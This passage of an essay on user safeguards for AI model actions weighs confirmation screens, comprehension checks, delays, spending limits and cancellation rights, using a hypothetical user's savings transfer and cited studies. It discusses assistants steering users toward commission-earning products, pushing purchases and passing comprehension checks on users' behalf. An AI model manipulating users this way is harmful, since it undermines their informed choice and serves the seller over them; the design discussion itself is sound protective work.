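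The extra refusals of harmless requests also matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in this experiment, replacing the short description with the new screen would stop about three more harmful requests and 58 more harmless ones. People would probably become less suspicious if most requests were harmless, so both numbers could fall. Even so, this screen makes more sense for a few serious requests than for every bill.

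Ana's savings request could begin with the purpose she gave the assistant, such as keeping money available for repairs. It would then disclose that she can't withdraw the $18,000 for five years and that the provider earns a commission. These facts should come from the seller's terms, because stating consequences clearly doesn't help if the assistant has left out the most important one.

### Questions and comprehension checks

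Some designers make users answer a question before they can accept an AI system's proposal, with disappointing results so far. In one version of the Watchdog experiment, participants had to write a reply before continuing. They followed 63.0% of the steered recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from the 71.7% with no warning or the 53.7% with a warning they could dismiss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues set no standard for the reply, so a few careless words were enough to continue.

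The type of question may matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second about what would happen if a step changed, and a third about both. A fourth group got no questions.

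People asked about the plan's assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people asked about changes to it, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, although that group accepted flawed work most often, so users' opinions are a poor guide to which questions protect them.

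A comprehension check is more demanding because the user can get it wrong. Before the transfer, the provider could ask Ana, "When will you be able to take this money out?" If she answers "any time", the provider knows she doesn't understand what she is about to approve. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the screens that produced better comprehension also led to fewer harmful approvals. But the researchers measured comprehension without requiring people to pass a test, so the effect of such a requirement is unknown.

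A check like this would take less than a minute, but it could reduce some people's independence. If a wrong answer permanently blocked the transfer, the provider would be stopping Ana from deciding what to do with her own money. It would be better to explain the term again and ask once more. "I don't know, but I trust the assistant" could also be an acceptable answer if it led to a conversation with an independent adviser. Ana also has to answer without the assistant's help, since an assistant that fills in forms could easily pass the test for her.

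As the Haitian trial shows, someone can answer correctly and still not feel free to refuse. A second question could check for this: "What do you think will happen if you say no?" If Ana thinks her bills will go unpaid, the provider has to correct this belief or, if it's true, change its terms.

### Delay, limits and second chances

A waiting period lets a tired user recover and an informed user ask someone else, but it does less for a user who will ask the same assistant again. Dennis Pritler thought about his gift for a year, but that didn't make up for the lack of independent advice. If the assistant keeps recommending the savings product during the wait, the delay may even increase the assistant's influence. The assistant should therefore answer Ana's questions during that time but not raise the subject itself.

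For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the assistant goes ahead unless the user cancels. This saves effort and seems fine for a renewal, but it treats silence as permission, which is the wrong default for someone who rarely questions the assistant. For a large transfer, the assistant should do nothing until Ana says yes a second time. Yan didn't test the countdown, and direct evidence is lacking on how waiting periods affect users' approval of an assistant's actions. The drawback of waiting is easier to see, since a week's delay hardly matters for a five-year product but could lose someone a flat or a cheap flight.

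Spending limits protect users even when they aren't paying attention, but they need to cover totals as well as single payments. In Yan's experiment, about 61% of participants with an "ask" rule for spending approved $12 of travel insurance that they hadn't asked for. Ana should be able to raise her own limit, but the increase could take effect the next day, so that the assistant can't talk her into a higher limit and a purchase in the same conversation.

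A right to reverse a decision helps only if it lasts until the user has a reason to use it. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial advice can come late. A 14-day right to cancel might therefore run out years before Ana needed the money and discovered the lock-up. But a right to leave at any time would turn the product into an ordinary account, and the seller would probably stop paying the better rate.

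A reasonable compromise would be to start the cancellation period only when Ana receives a plain notice of the lock-up and the commission, sent to her directly rather than through the assistant. Sixty days would give her time to show it to someone. Late information can change some decisions, as it did for a few of Salvi and colleagues' book buyers, but a user who depends on her assistant may never open the notice. A right to cancel is therefore a poor substitute for good advice before the transfer.

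A provider can return money, but it can't unsend a message or fully remove Ana's conversations from a trained model. When an action can't be reversed, the delay has to come before it. An assistant could hold a sensitive message for ten minutes or keep deleted photographs for a month, which would be a small burden.

### A proportionate set for Ana

Applying every safeguard to every request would make the assistant nearly useless and cause more of the fatigue that was probably one reason Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands. Ana's three requests differ in size, in who benefits, and in how easily she can undo them, so they need different safeguards.

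A standing permission is enough for the $40 renewal. Ana could allow renewals of subscriptions she already has, up to $50 each and $150 a month in total. The assistant would notify her a few days before each payment, and in this case it would mention that she hasn't used the subscription since spring. She could cancel with one tap. This would take her a few seconds, and if she ignores the message, she loses at most $40.

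The savings transfer justifies a lot more trouble. The provider should give up its commission if it can. Otherwise, the process could go like this:

1. The seller sends Ana a one-page statement of the lock-up, the fees, the commission and the main alternatives, by post or phone if the assistant reads all her mail.
2. Ana says in her own words when she could get the money back and what she expects to happen if she refuses.
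3. She discusses the statement with someone she has chosen, who has no stake in the sale. A rival company's assistant could help them prepare questions, but it wouldn't replace this conversation.
4. After a week in which the assistant hasn't raised the subject, she approves the transfer again or lets it lapse.
5. She can cancel for 60 days after receiving the statement.

This might take Ana two hours, which seems reasonable for a five-year commitment of $18,000. It would be excessive for moving the same sum between two of her own accounts, because she could move it back the next morning. The retired bookkeeper could reasonably skip the conversation with an adviser if she can explain the terms and give her own reason for wanting the product. The provider wouldn't have to decide which of them is dependent, since their answers to the same questions would show who needs more help.

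If Ana wants to buy the product against her adviser's clear advice, and the only reason she can give is that the assistant recommended it, the provider could decline to arrange the sale through the assistant. She could still buy directly from the seller, which would be less convenient but would leave the decision to her.

The provider should ask her separately about using her data for training and for tailored offers, and keep both off until she turns them on. She would choose on a page that the assistant can't read, with a guarantee that its service will stay the same whatever she chooses. An adviser is less necessary here, because she can refuse both uses without losing anything she has now. Training is hard to undo, so the provider should wait 30 days after she agrees before using any of her conversations, and let her withdraw them completely during that time. After that, she could still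 stop the provider from using new ones.

If the law allows the tailored offers at all, her permission should expire after a year unless she renews it. Each offer should include a link that lets her withdraw the permission. An offer of another five-year savings product would still need all the steps listed for the transfer.
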